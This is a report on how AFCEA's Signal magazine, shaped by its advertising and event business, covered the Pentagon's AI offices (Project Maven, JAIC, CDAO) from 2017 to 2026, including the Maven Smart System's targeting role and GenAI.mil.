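# Signal Magazine's Coverage of Project Maven, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office

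## Signal magazine and the three Pentagon AI offices

Signal is the monthly magazine of AFCEA International, a nonprofit association whose members include military officers, civil servants, academics and companies that sell technology to armed forces. Since 2017 the Pentagon has set up three organizations to bring artificial intelligence into military use: Project Maven (2017), the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, or JAIC (2018), and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2022). Their leaders have spoken at AFCEA events, and Signal's articles on some of those talks record what they told an audience of officers and suppliers. But AFCEA organizes the events, employs the reporters and sells advertising to the suppliers, so how complete the coverage is depends partly on how the magazine is funded.

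### Readers and revenue

Signal began in 1946, the same year as AFCEA. *About SIGNAL* describes the magazine as AFCEA's official publication, and members receive it at no additional cost. A small in-house staff in Fairfax, Virginia, just outside Washington, produces the magazine and its online news pages, which AFCEA calls SIGNAL Media. AFCEA's brochure for prospective members, *Empowering Innovation. Connecting Leaders. Advancing Global Security*, lists more than 30,000 individual members, more than 1,700 corporate members and about 140 chapters. In it, AFCEA promises companies that join "brand exposure to key government buyers and decision-makers".

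Signal's circulation, print and digital combined, averaged 33,500 in fiscal year 2025. That figure, like most public information about the magazine's readers, comes from material AFCEA prepares for advertisers. AFCEA's brochure, the *2026 Media Planner*, reports that half of the active-duty military readers are officers and a third are enlisted. Among industry readers, a fifth are chief executives, presidents or vice presidents, and 34% retired from the military or government and now do similar work in the private sector. AFCEA's web page for advertisers, the *SIGNAL Media Planner*, states in large type that 50% "are active duty military officers" and 20% hold those top corporate posts, which makes it easy to mistake these percentages for shares of the whole readership. It is unclear how much of the whole readership is active-duty military or works in industry.

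AFCEA also tells advertisers that nearly two-thirds of the audience take part in buying decisions, and that more than half took a "buying action" because of an advertisement in Signal. It defines that term broadly, to include visiting an advertiser's website or mentioning the advertisement to a coworker as well as ordering or recommending a product. One in five readers was evaluating or buying AI products, compared with 35% for cybersecurity products. These purchasing figures come from a 2020 survey of members and subscribers, so they predate both the CDAO and ChatGPT, and AFCEA's sales staff had an incentive to pick flattering results. They are still good evidence of what AFCEA thinks it is selling. Bruce Crawford, the retired Army lieutenant general who heads the association, tells advertisers that Signal's content can "inform innovation and influence purchasing decisions".

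A full-page color advertisement in Signal costs $9,800 for a single issue. Companies can also buy articles. For $16,500, Signal's writers interview a company's experts and produce a two-page feature on a topic the company chooses; small businesses can buy one page for $5,000. For $6,825, a Signal journalist records a 20-minute video interview with a company's executive for AFCEA's Executive Video Series, and Signal's website runs a summary article. One piece in the series features the chief technology officer of the data company Cloudera on the data that machine learning needs. It is unclear what Cloudera paid, if anything. Four times a year, the magazine also prints The Emerging Edge, a section on AI, quantum computing and similar technologies, and AFCEA offers advertisers a $9,350 package for it.

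News and sales also overlap in the staff's jobs. AFCEA's staff list places editorial, advertising and marketing under one vice president, Sandra Jontz, who was a journalist for more than two decades, including at Signal and at the military newspaper Stars and Stripes. Kimberly Underwood, who directs the online news, has also hosted more than 100 live webinars and a dozen videos with technology executives. Companies pay $16,500 for a webinar with a Signal moderator. A supplier may therefore deal with the same person both as a reporter and as the host of a paid event, though this does not make any news article false.

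### From the conference stage to the page

AFCEA and its chapters hold hundreds of events a year. The flagship conferences include TechNet Cyber in Baltimore, TechNet Augusta for the Army's cyber forces, WEST in San Diego for the sea services, and the Intelligence and National Security Summit near Washington, which AFCEA runs with another association, INSA. Government and military staff register for free, and AFCEA sells exhibition space and sponsorships to companies. WEST drew 10,449 participants in 2025, 44% of them from the military and government.

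When an official speaks on a panel or in an onstage interview at an AFCEA event, a Signal reporter attends and the article appears online. During the larger conferences, AFCEA also emails each day's coverage to everyone who registered. One sponsor per event can place its logo and a 120-word message in these emails for $6,825. Signal then collects the stories by conference. The list for AFCEA's *TechNet Augusta 2021* (2021) includes an article on the Army's network technology needs and another on the first delivery of Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's effort to let data flow between all the services' sensors, commanders and weapons. AFCEA also hands out the printed magazine at its conferences and adds every attendee, speaker, sponsor and exhibitor to a contact database that it offers to advertisers.

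AFCEA sometimes connects companies with the military itself. In 2020 the Army published a list of problems it wanted industry to solve, some of which called for AI and machine learning. AFCEA gathered more than 60 proposed solutions, had its technical committee review them and passed the collection to Army leaders as AFCEA's *2020 Solutions Showcase* (2020). That October AFCEA and Signal opened a webinar channel to accompany the showcase.

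This arrangement gives Signal access to officials. Two heads of the CDAO have appeared in its pages through talks at AFCEA events. The arrangement also favors details useful to companies deciding what to offer the Pentagon, such as which data problem an office wants solved, which program has changed hands, and what an official would like industry to build.

This access is not exclusive, though. Photographs and notices in CDAO's *Newsroom* show its leaders at the World Defense Show and at a 2026 summit held by Amazon's cloud business, which is itself a supplier. Signal is also not the only publication that covers AFCEA's own events. The trade publication Defense Daily reported on an online AFCEA talk by the JAIC's director in *JAIC Director Places Battlefield AI As Top Priority*. A remark made at an AFCEA event may therefore not have appeared in Signal.

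The arrangement might discourage criticism from outside. AFCEA needs officials to keep accepting invitations and companies to keep paying for booths, and an article that embarrassed either would put that at risk. The choice of speakers also shapes the coverage, because a reporter covering a panel mostly quotes the panel. Signal's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* (2026) covers a session at the Intelligence and National Security Summit with Cameron Stanley, then head of the CDAO, a general from the Defense Intelligence Agency and the chief executive of an AI company. The moderator was a retired general who now runs his own company. The article quotes the two officials and nobody from outside the session. Another conference report, *AI/ML, More Than Buzzword Bingo* (2023), opens with the views of a senior vice president at Booz Allen Hamilton on how to train AI. Booz Allen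 had earlier won what was then the JAIC's largest contract, as Defense Daily reported.

By comparison, in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026), Brandi Vincent of the trade site DefenseScoop followed up on information the Pentagon had taken off a website. Vincent asked who was running the Maven Smart System, the data and targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm a name. An anonymous source said the program director had left the job, and two former insiders, one of them named, criticized the secrecy. DefenseScoop also sells advertising and promotes events, so defense industry money does not by itself rule out such reporting. A likelier reason for the difference is that DefenseScoop, unlike Signal, does not belong to an association whose members include both the officials and their suppliers.

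This argument rests on incentives, not on any known case of a sponsor or official changing a Signal story. AFCEA commits the magazine to gathering and distributing information "based on journalistic ethics" and promises "accurate, unbiased and ethical reporting". Some of the magazine's practice fits that promise. The 2026 article on Stanley ends by disclosing that AFCEA co-hosts the summit and that SIGNAL Media is AFCEA's official outlet. Signal also prints blunt remarks that officials make at these events, such as Stanley's comment that it was "absolutely terrifying" how far the Pentagon still had to go. But the criticism in these articles comes from the people running the programs, who decide which failings to bring up.

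### The three offices, 2017 to 2026

Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work created Project Maven, formally the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, on April 26, 2017. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gave the team the job of quickly turning the Pentagon's mass of data into usable intelligence. The first task was drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State, in which software was to identify 38 classes of objects, according to the Department of War. He placed the team under the under secretary of defense for intelligence but had it report directly to Work, with monthly updates. As director, he chose Air Force Lieutenant General John "Jack" Shanahan, the official on the under secretary's staff responsible for intelligence support to combat forces.

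The JAIC followed in June 2018, with a remit well beyond intelligence. It was to deliver AI tools faster, spread their use across the department and coordinate existing AI projects. It sat in the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to a profile of Shanahan from CTC at West Point, a terrorism research center at the US Military Academy. Shanahan moved from Maven to lead the JAIC and addressed a Senate subcommittee as its director on March 12, 2019 (Shanahan, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*).

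Nand Mulchandani, a veteran of several Silicon Valley startups, joined the center in 2019 and became its chief technology officer. He was also briefly acting director in 2020, according to *Sustainment Transformation*, an interview in the Army's logistics magazine, *Army Sustainment*. That September, while still acting director, he told Pentagon reporters that the department's AI community had gone from "AI pioneers to being AI practitioners", according to the Department of War. Lieutenant General Michael Groen of the Marine Corps took over on October 1, 2020, according to his official biography, JAIC's *Lieutenant General Michael S. Groen*. He came from the National Security Agency and had earlier been director of intelligence for the Joint Staff.

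In December 2021 the Pentagon created the post of chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, and the office of the same name took shape in February 2022. (The letters CDAO stand for both.) It brought together four bodies, which CDAO's *Organization* lists in its official history:

- the JAIC;
- the Defense Digital Service, a technology team in the defense secretary's office;
- the office of the Chief Data Officer;
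- Advana, a data analytics platform that had belonged to the Pentagon's comptroller.

An early news report, GovCIO Media's *DOD Reveals More Details for New Chief Digital and AI Officer*, listed the chief information officer instead of the chief data officer. This looks like a mistake, since the same article says the chief information officer would continue to lead on core computing infrastructure. The article is more useful on how Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks divided responsibilities. The under secretary for research and engineering would set technology strategy, and the CDAO would lead AI adoption and policy for its responsible use.

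The handover took time, at least on paper. A local AFCEA chapter, AFCEA Quantico-Potomac (2022), still billed Groen as director of the JAIC for a lunch talk on March 10, 2022. The first permanent head of the CDAO was Craig Martell, who had led machine learning at Dropbox and AI teams at LinkedIn, as Demarest noted in *Pentagon's AI ambitions require high-quality data, CDAO's Martell says*. Ten months into the job, Martell argued for better data in a talk at TechNet Cyber in 2023 that Signal covered. He was later chief technology officer at Lockheed Martin, one of the Pentagon's largest suppliers, when he spoke at the conference covered in AIAA's *In the Race Against China, U.S. AI Leadership Depends on High-Quality Data*. Radha Plumb and then Douglas Matty ran the CDAO between Martell and Stanley, who was in charge by 2026.

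The CDAO's head was at first a principal staff assistant, the Pentagon's term for a senior official who answers directly to the secretary or deputy secretary. By the end of 2025 the Pentagon had moved the office down a level, reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering.

Project Maven, meanwhile, had split. In April 2022 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, announced that his agency would take over Maven's imagery work, according to Defense One's *NGA Will Take Over Pentagon's Flagship AI Program* (2022). The transfer came in January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The software company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, a large part of Maven. In spring 2026 the Pentagon consolidated oversight of that system under the CDAO, which had already absorbed Maven's successor.

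On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Stanley stayed in charge, and the Pentagon said that existing programs and contracts with industry would continue. An earlier CDAO leadership page named nine officials, including the Maven Smart System's program director, but Vincent found that by late November the new site listed only Stanley and his deputy.

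Two articles are the main evidence of what the offices' leaders told Signal's readers. *Quality Data and Validation Are Critical for AI* covers Martell's 2023 talk, and *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* covers Stanley's 2026 talk.

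## Project Maven and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, 2017 to 2021

Signal mentioned the JAIC in at least two articles between 2018 and 2021, one based on an interview and the other on a Pentagon press conference. The center's leaders also spoke at AFCEA events in those years, but much of the record of their remarks comes from other outlets.

### Drone video and the first algorithms

Project Maven began because analysts had too little time to review drone video. The US was flying ScanEagle, Gray Eagle and Reaper drones against the Islamic State, and a single drone with their type of video sensors produced many terabytes of data a day, according to a December 2017 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A team of analysts working around the clock could analyze only a fraction of it. Shanahan told the GEOINT 2017 geospatial intelligence conference that adding 1,000 more analysts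 was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude*.

Work's April 2017 memo formally established the team, but part of the effort was older. In OTH Journal's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan* (2018), Shanahan called Maven "a project that already existed". The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, under Will Roper, had been applying machine learning to overhead imagery, and Shanahan's team joined forces with it and kept the name. The team then looked for partners among companies, universities and national laboratories. It held an industry day in Silver Spring, Maryland, on October 24, 2017, according to Pellerin's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges*.

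Maven used supervised learning. People label the objects in stored video, and the software adjusts itself until its labels mostly match theirs. It then labels objects in new video, and an analyst decides which of them matter. Maven's team first deployed the software in late 2017. Its reported accuracy rose from about 60% to about 80%, a large gain, but a single percentage does not separate missed objects from false alarms. That difference would matter a great deal to an analyst looking for one vehicle. According to Agence France-Presse's *War, accelerated* (2026), Maven has since grown into a battlefield system that combines satellite imagery, sensor data and troop intelligence and recommends strikes.

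Signal's *September 2017* (2017) issue, published five months after Maven's launch, included a section on AI and autonomy. None of the issue's headlines names Maven, but one feature in the section, AFCEA's *Rethinking Cognition*, covers the same kind of technology. It describes the military's plans for computer vision and machine learning and connects them to the "third offset strategy", the Pentagon's plan to stay ahead of Russia and China with next-generation technology.

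### Google's withdrawal

Google supplied image recognition technology to Maven. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest against the work, and that June the company said it would not renew the contract. The protest is still a prominent part of Maven's history and comes up in DefenseScoop's *Katrina Manson*, a podcast episode about the journalist's 2026 book on the program.

In February 2019 Shanahan, by then head of the JAIC, said the Pentagon could not reach its AI goals without the country's largest technology companies. Defense Daily reported that he planned to be more open about what the Pentagon's programs were for. In 2020 the JAIC's new acting director, Mulchandani, said that "Google and many others" were working with the center, according to Breaking Defense's *Gen. John Shanahan*, a page of story summaries.

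Signal mentioned Maven about four months after Google's decision, in an interview with Dana Deasy, then the Pentagon's chief information officer. The article calls Maven "high-profile" and does not mention Google.

### The JAIC in Signal's pages

Signal published the interview *Dana Deasy Drives Toward Digital Modernization* on October 1, 2018, according to *Dana Deasy Talks Cyber, Cloud Efforts for DoD's Digital Modernization Strategy* (Edwards, 2018). Deasy was setting up the JAIC at the time. Most of what the article reports about the center comes from the memo that created it, signed by Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan (a different Shanahan from the general). The JAIC would run "national mission initiatives", large AI projects aimed at urgent problems shared by several parts of the military. It would build a common stock of tools, data and expertise, and would collaborate on any project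 with a budget above $15 million. It would also take over Project Maven, although the NGA eventually took over Maven's imagery work.

Deasy also said the center would spend the rest of 2018 hiring staff, choosing its first initiatives and finding a location, and would start work on the tools in 2019.

Deasy said little about what might hold AI back, except that it needed a cloud to run on. "You have to have a foundational cloud," he said. The Pentagon had already built a lot of cloud computing, but in a "disjointed, disparate" way. It planned to fix this with JEDI, a single-supplier contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Signal did print outside criticism here, though only of the cloud plans, reporting that critics thought the contract favored Amazon and that Oracle had filed a protest against it. Breaking Defense later listed the cloud among three things the JAIC needed, along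 with more staff and new purchasing authority, and noted that JEDI was running late.

Signal's *TechNet Cyber 2019* lists eight stories from that year's AFCEA conference. Two of the headlines are about AI, and none of the eight names the JAIC. One of the two AI stories, *The Dark Art of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes no JAIC official. It covers an onstage conversation between Mathew Gaston of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and Fletcher Previn, IBM's chief information officer. Gaston called building deep learning systems "almost a black art" and wanted a professional discipline of AI engineering, so that users would know where a system might fail. Previn warned that attackers could alter the data that a vision system uses, and that surprisingly little data could make a self-driving system mistake a stop sign for a green light.

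Shanahan spoke at an AFCEA conference in the JAIC's early days. A column in the trade magazine National Defense, available through the database vLex, quotes him at "a recent industry conference hosted by AFCEA International". The conference was probably TechNet Cyber 2019. If so, National Defense reported on the head of the Pentagon's AI center at AFCEA's own event, while Signal's headlines did not mention the center.

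Headlines are weak evidence of what an article covers, however. In the contents list of Signal's *October 2018* (2018) issue, the headline and summary for the Deasy interview mention neither AI nor the JAIC, but the article describes the center in some detail. Any of the 2019 stories on data or on the Defense Information Systems Agency could also quote a JAIC official. The 2019 list may also be incomplete, since the equivalent index for the next year, Signal's *TechNet Cyber 2020*, continues past its first eight headlines.

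The same caution applies to the magazine's AI-themed issue, *March 2019* (2019). Its AI headlines cover machine learning at the Army Research Laboratory, a program at the research agency DARPA and software that fakes fingerprints. None names the JAIC, although Shanahan testified about it to the Senate that month. Together, the headlines suggest that Signal's editors did not treat the center as a selling point, but they cannot show that the magazine ignored it.

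### What held AI back

At the AFCEA conference that National Defense covered, Shanahan complained of "too many pilots, too many prototypes" and too much research that never reached operational use. Earlier projects had produced "true bespoke solutions", each built for one user, and the programs had not learned from one another.

The center soon had its own problem handing over a project. In late March 2020 it began Project Salus with US Northern Command and the National Guard Bureau as part of the military's response to the pandemic, according to the JAIC. Salus combined data from many sources to predict where supplies would run short, so that front-line workers could get equipment. By May 20 users at both organizations had tested it. Defense One's *Pentagon looks to expand JAIC's supply chain pilot* (2020) reports that Nathaniel Bastian, who led the JAIC's data science and engineering division,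 told an event held by AFCEA and George Mason University that the center was still looking for an organization to take Salus over and had given itself until June 1 to find one.

Data was a more basic difficulty. In June 2019, Mark Beall, the JAIC's chief of strategic engagement and policy, told the AI World Government Conference, which AFCEA did not run, that officials may have underestimated how far back they were starting. He asked why the Pentagon had begun with an AI strategy rather than a data strategy, according to C4ISRNET's *A new problem for artificial intelligence* (2019).

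Signal's own reporting on the data problem came later and relied on an official from a different office. At TechNet Cyber in October 2021, Kelly Fletcher, who was standing in as the Pentagon's chief information officer, spoke about the combatant commands, the 11 headquarters that run military operations, most of them responsible for a region. She said the commands were at "different levels of data maturity", held different data sets and had "wildly diverse missions". The resulting article, *Enabling Artificial Intelligence at the Combatant Commands*, does not name the JAIC.

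Defense Daily reported that Shanahan raised the JAIC's need for its own purchasing authority at an online AFCEA event in 2020. In the same talk, he made battlefield AI the center's top priority for the coming year, so the JAIC was about to spend more on contractors' work, such as smart sensors, without full control over how it bought that work. Congress later gave the center limited purchasing authority on a trial basis. Signal quoted Groen telling reporters in 2021 that this authority let the JAIC offer "a much broader array of support services".

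Groen made a surprise appearance at an online talk by Mulchandani in October 2020 and answered a question about staff. "What we need are warfighters," he said, according to an article on the US Navy's website. He disagreed with the common view that the military mainly lacked data scientists. He gave the example of an expert in fires, the military's word for artillery, missiles and other lethal effects. Somebody has to sit down with that expert and work out what the decision is, which rules govern it and which data inform it. Without that knowledge, Groen said, AI applied to the decision is "useless". Few people know both warfighting and data science, which makes the shortage harder to fix by recruiting, and Groen wanted a training pipeline for different kinds of AI work.

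### From building AI to spreading it

Under Shanahan, the JAIC set out to build working AI systems, but under Mulchandani and then Groen it put more effort into helping others build them. Mulchandani compared this to the victory gardens of the Second World War, when many households each grew a little food. Lopez (2020), in *Defense Department Official Says 'Victory Garden' Approach Could Aid AI Effort*, reported that he asked staff at a Pentagon symposium in September 2020 to look for tasks in their own work that were rich in data or open to automation. By February 2021 he was describing a shift from the center's warfighting projects toward data infrastructure and tools for developers across the armed forces, according to Munoz (2021).

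Groen explained the change by saying that the JAIC was "not big enough to build all the AIs for everybody in the department", Breaking Defense reported, and that every service and agency would develop its own. The center could supply expertise, ready-made contracts and the Joint Common Foundation, a set of cloud-based software development tools. In November 2021, Federal News Network's *JAIC driving more AI capabilities to where DoD needs them* (2021) reported that the center had reached its third phase. GovCIO Media also described it as moving from promoting AI adoption to integrating AI into the military's work.

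Signal covered part of this shift in *Specialized Teams Could Lift Combatant Commands' Use of AI*, from 2021. The article drew on a Pentagon press conference with Groen and Bob Work, by then vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the government. The commission wanted every combatant command to have its own AI team, with data scientists, testers and software engineers. Smaller groups from these teams would work beside the troops and look for ways to use AI. Work hoped this would "establish a pull" for AI, so that demand would come from the people who had to use it. A Signal reporter later got a fuller account of the teams from Tara Rigler, the commission's communications director.

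The article's best evidence that the commands wanted AI is an exercise in which Northern Command and NORAD, the US-Canadian air defense command, tried three decision aids called Cosmos, Lattice and Gaia in a worldwide scenario against two strong adversaries. Their commander, General Glen VanHerck, then called for more AI. Groen said the commands had "caught a glimpse of what the future might look like", and reported "positive momentum" toward AI at scale. He also said that moving the JAIC directly under the deputy secretary had helped. But the exercise was still a trial, and the article doesn't give the number of AI systems in routine use, which a reader would need to judge whether the military had moved beyond Shanahan's pilot projects.

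Later that year the Pentagon tried something close to the commission's idea. Fletcher told TechNet Cyber that her office was sending data and AI teams to each command under a program that Deputy Secretary Hicks had announced in June. The teams would bring tools and ask each command what data it had and which problems it wanted to solve. Four years after Maven's launch, Fletcher still expected them to find data problems that "we didn't even know about".

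### Culture and technology

JAIC leaders came to see the Pentagon's culture and organization as bigger obstacles to AI than its technology. In March 2021 Groen named culture and process as the biggest barriers to adopting AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lt. Gen. Michael S. Groen*. At IC IT Day, a conference run by AFCEA's Northern Virginia chapter, JAIC officials worried that the department's many AI projects would not work together. They saw this mainly as an organizational and cultural problem, according to Breaking Defense's *Culture, Not Tech, Is Obstacle To JADC2*. The problem had become more pressing as more offices built their own AI, which left more incompatible systems to connect.

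Yet the same officials kept describing technical gaps. At IC IT Day, the JAIC's deputy director called AI "not a panacea" and warned that adding it to old systems would not get them to communicate with each other. Groen said he could get any service he wanted on his iPhone in the Pentagon parking lot, but none of them on a defense network. "The biggest competitive threat is our own obsolescence," he said. Wash100's *Lt. Gen. Michael Groen Says DOD Must Avoid AI Obsolescence* (Chelednik, 2021) reported his remarks on March 31, less than three weeks after the story in which he put culture and process first.

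The iPhone comparison fits the cultural explanation. Anybody could buy the technology, so if the Pentagon did not have it, the fault lay in how the Pentagon bought and ran its networks. The explanation also fits what happened when Congress gave the JAIC purchasing authority, which removed an obstacle without any new invention. But if "culture and process" covers purchasing rules, chains of command and every old system that nobody replaced, then nearly any failure counts as cultural and the claim is hard to test.

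Some of the gaps would remain even in a willing organization with modern networks. Gaston and Previn, for example, warned in Signal about AI systems that an attacker can fool. After they retired, Shanahan and Groen described generative AI's tendency to fabricate information as "a showstopper" for the time being, according to Breaking Defense. In April 2025, Shanahan said that the military would have to overhaul how it tests its technology as well as its strategy and tactics, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lt. Gen. John "Jack" Shanahan*.

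Fletcher gave the plainest example in her talk at TechNet Cyber. She wanted to know whether the commands had enough computing power in the right places, and enough network capacity to move their data. She was most concerned about units at the front, where an enemy can disrupt communications. JADC2 was "100 percent reliant" on those links, she said, and in some cases "we are going to be disconnected". A disconnected unit can use AI only if it runs on the equipment the unit has with it.

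## The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, 2022 to 2026

Signal ran at least four articles on the CDAO between 2022 and 2026. Two are short news items about appointments, and two are longer reports on Martell's and Stanley's talks.

AFCEA's *Pentagon Names Deputy Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer*, from 2022, relies on a press release in which John Sherman, then acting head of the CDAO, predicted that his new deputy, Margaret Palmieri, would ensure that the office "cuts through the bureaucracy to get things done". AFCEA's *Radha Plumb To Head DoD's AI Office*, from 2024, includes some original reporting. The Pentagon did not explain why Plumb was replacing Martell, so Signal asked Martell's office and reported that it declined to comment. Plumb had just told an AFCEA conference that the Pentagon needed "a more creative acquisition process" and a wider range of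 suppliers. Her successor, Matty, left to work on the Golden Dome missile defense project, according to DefenseScoop. Stanley's appointment in January 2026 gave the CDAO its fourth permanent head in less than four years.

### Martell's case for better data

At TechNet Cyber in 2023, Martell described a hierarchy of needs with good data as its foundation. Signal reported that he said the data must be correct, have an owner, be easy to access and be updated often enough. The Pentagon's data was "very stovepiped", meaning each organization kept its own and others could not easily reach it.

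Martell blamed this on the habit of treating data as an asset, because people protect assets. He wanted the Pentagon to treat data as a product, with customers, whose needs may conflict, and an owner whose job is to help them succeed. An official who loses little by refusing requests for data would then have failed if nobody could use it. Signal's account leaves open who would decide when a customer's needs conflict with secrecy, which is often a good reason to guard military data.

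Even when data is accessible, somebody has to label it before it can train an AI system, or in Martell's words tell the system that "this is A and this is B". He considered this the hardest part of the work, and it is also expensive. NGA later planned to spend more than $700 million on labeling images, nearly as much as the world had spent on data labeling two years earlier.

Martell applied the same thinking to JADC2. He told the audience that it was not a product or a set of tools but "a way that we need to do business", which required changes in policy as well as technology. This was a useful warning to suppliers, but the Pentagon's progress is hard to judge because a way of doing business has no delivery date. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework for JADC2 and no concrete goals to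 track. It also found restrictive data rules, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained that too much data was "stranded" and called data hoarding a national security risk, Air University reported. He gave every part of the department 30 days to submit a catalog of its data to the CDAO.

Asked about ChatGPT, Martell said, "I'm scared to death." He argued that such a model writes fluently and authoritatively but does not understand context, so people trust answers they should check. He advised people to use it only for fun unless they were willing to validate the sources. He also asked suppliers for tools that help users detect wrong answers, not just more software that generates text.

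### GenAI.mil

Over the next two years, the Pentagon moved from studying generative AI to putting it into general use. In August 2023 it set up Task Force Lima, under the CDAO, to assess and coordinate generative AI, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Chief Outlines Needs To Scale Generative AI Use Across DoD*. Plumb closed the task force in December 2024 and announced an AI Rapid Capabilities Office. A year later Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives the Pentagon's workforce access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. Fortune (2026) reported that some staff at first suspected a cyberattack. In a memo, Hegseth told them that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day".

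At the 2026 Intelligence and National Security Summit, Stanley said his office had "recreated the entire generative AI experience" available outside the Pentagon. Signal quoted him as saying the difference was that staff could use the best commercial models on government data. He said Grok and ChatGPT were coming "very, very soon", and both arrived on August 31.

GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 daily users at launch to 1.5 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, which cited the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Training did not keep pace. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that the platform had over 1.2 million users and that more than 30,000 people had been trained, or about one for every 40 users. The training figure may leave out courses that the services run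 themselves, but most users had probably still started without the instruction in checking answers that Martell's warning called for.

The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* points out that users can now get a second and third opinion from other models. Comparing answers will catch some errors, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a source the user has read.

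### What the Maven Smart System does

Stanley ran Project Maven from 2021 to 2022 and later worked at Amazon Web Services, according to CDAO's *Cameron Stanley*. The software that grew out of Maven is now his office's main contribution to combat operations.

The Maven Smart System puts data from many sources on one map. US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, used 179 data sources in its version in 2024. As CSIS describes the process, computer vision models search drone video and satellite images for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. The user selects a target, and the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, taking account of distance, fuel and time. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, let users ask questions in ordinary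 English and search for patterns across thousands of detections.

NGA Maven is narrower in scope. It finds and identifies objects in imagery and passes its detections to other programs, including the Maven Smart System. The Maven Smart System also takes in signals intelligence, social media posts and reports on the readiness of friendly units, according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025).

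The similar names of NGA Maven and the Maven Smart System cause confusion. In May 2025 the NGA's director said NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, and CSIS gives about the same figure for the Maven Smart System. Using Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months, CSIS put the total a year later at roughly 80,000. Stanley testified that the number was just over 50,000. Either growth was slower than Palantir claimed or the earlier figure mixed users of the two systems.

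Until 2026 the NGA produced the computer vision models, while the CDAO paid for the platform's licenses and managed its text functions. On March 9 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered all oversight of the Maven Smart System to move to the CDAO within 30 days. He also wanted the system to become a program of record, a formal acquisition program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of the fiscal year. Signal's article covers the move in one sentence and does not mention Palantir or the cost. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request included $2.3 billion for the system and a related program, the Joint Fires Network.

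The Pentagon's decision to turn Maven's best-known product into a program of record fits poorly with Stanley's account of why Maven worked. He told Congress that programs of record "are built for scale" and not for speed, and that Maven succeeded by breaking with that model and placing engineers beside the troops.

It also had to replace an important component, Anthropic's model Claude, which had powered the system's language functions. During contract talks the Pentagon demanded permission for "any lawful use" of Claude, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, which obliged contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, admitted that the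 department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that putting other models on classified networks took a lot of work. Reliance on one supplier was therefore itself an obstacle to adoption, though Signal's report of the summit does not mention it.

### Stanley's targeting figures

Stanley opened by saying that Fort Sill, where the Army trains its artillery, teaches that one cell coordinating fire support can handle about 13 to 14 targets a day. He put the pace in Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026, at over 1,000 targets a day, then added, "I mean 13,000 in 38 days".

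The two numbers do not match, since 13,000 targets over 38 days is an average of about 342 a day, roughly a third of Stanley's daily figure. He may have been thinking of the start of the war, since CSIS reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. He may also have said "I mean" to correct himself, but Signal printed both numbers without comment.

An average of 342 is still about 25 times what Fort Sill teaches. But Stanley compared a single cell with an entire campaign, in which many teams had aircraft, ships and missiles to work with, so the comparison doesn't show that AI produced a 25-fold gain. A fairer comparison would hold the task constant and vary the software. The nearest public example is a series of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that used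 more than 2,000 people. An exercise is easier than a war, but this is better evidence that the software saves labor.

Stanley's testimony also describes targeting timelines falling "from days into seconds" and, in a separate paragraph, the time to synchronize targeting in Central Command's region falling from weeks to hours. These may be different steps in the process, but he did not define either one. Neither figure measures whether the military hit the right target.

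### Computing power and staff

Faster targeting depends on computers to run the models. Stanley told the summit that his office had orders to establish an "AI arsenal" with enough capacity to process large amounts of data quickly. His testimony gives the design:

- national centers of at least 100 megawatts, to train the largest models on classified data;
- regional centers of at least 10 megawatts, to adapt models to local needs, such as the dialects in intercepted communications;
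- portable units of up to one megawatt, which can work without any outside connection.

The portable units address the problem that Fletcher raised in 2021, when she warned that troops at the front would lose their links to the network. Larger sites are vulnerable to attack. Early in the war, Iran attacked commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones and missiles.

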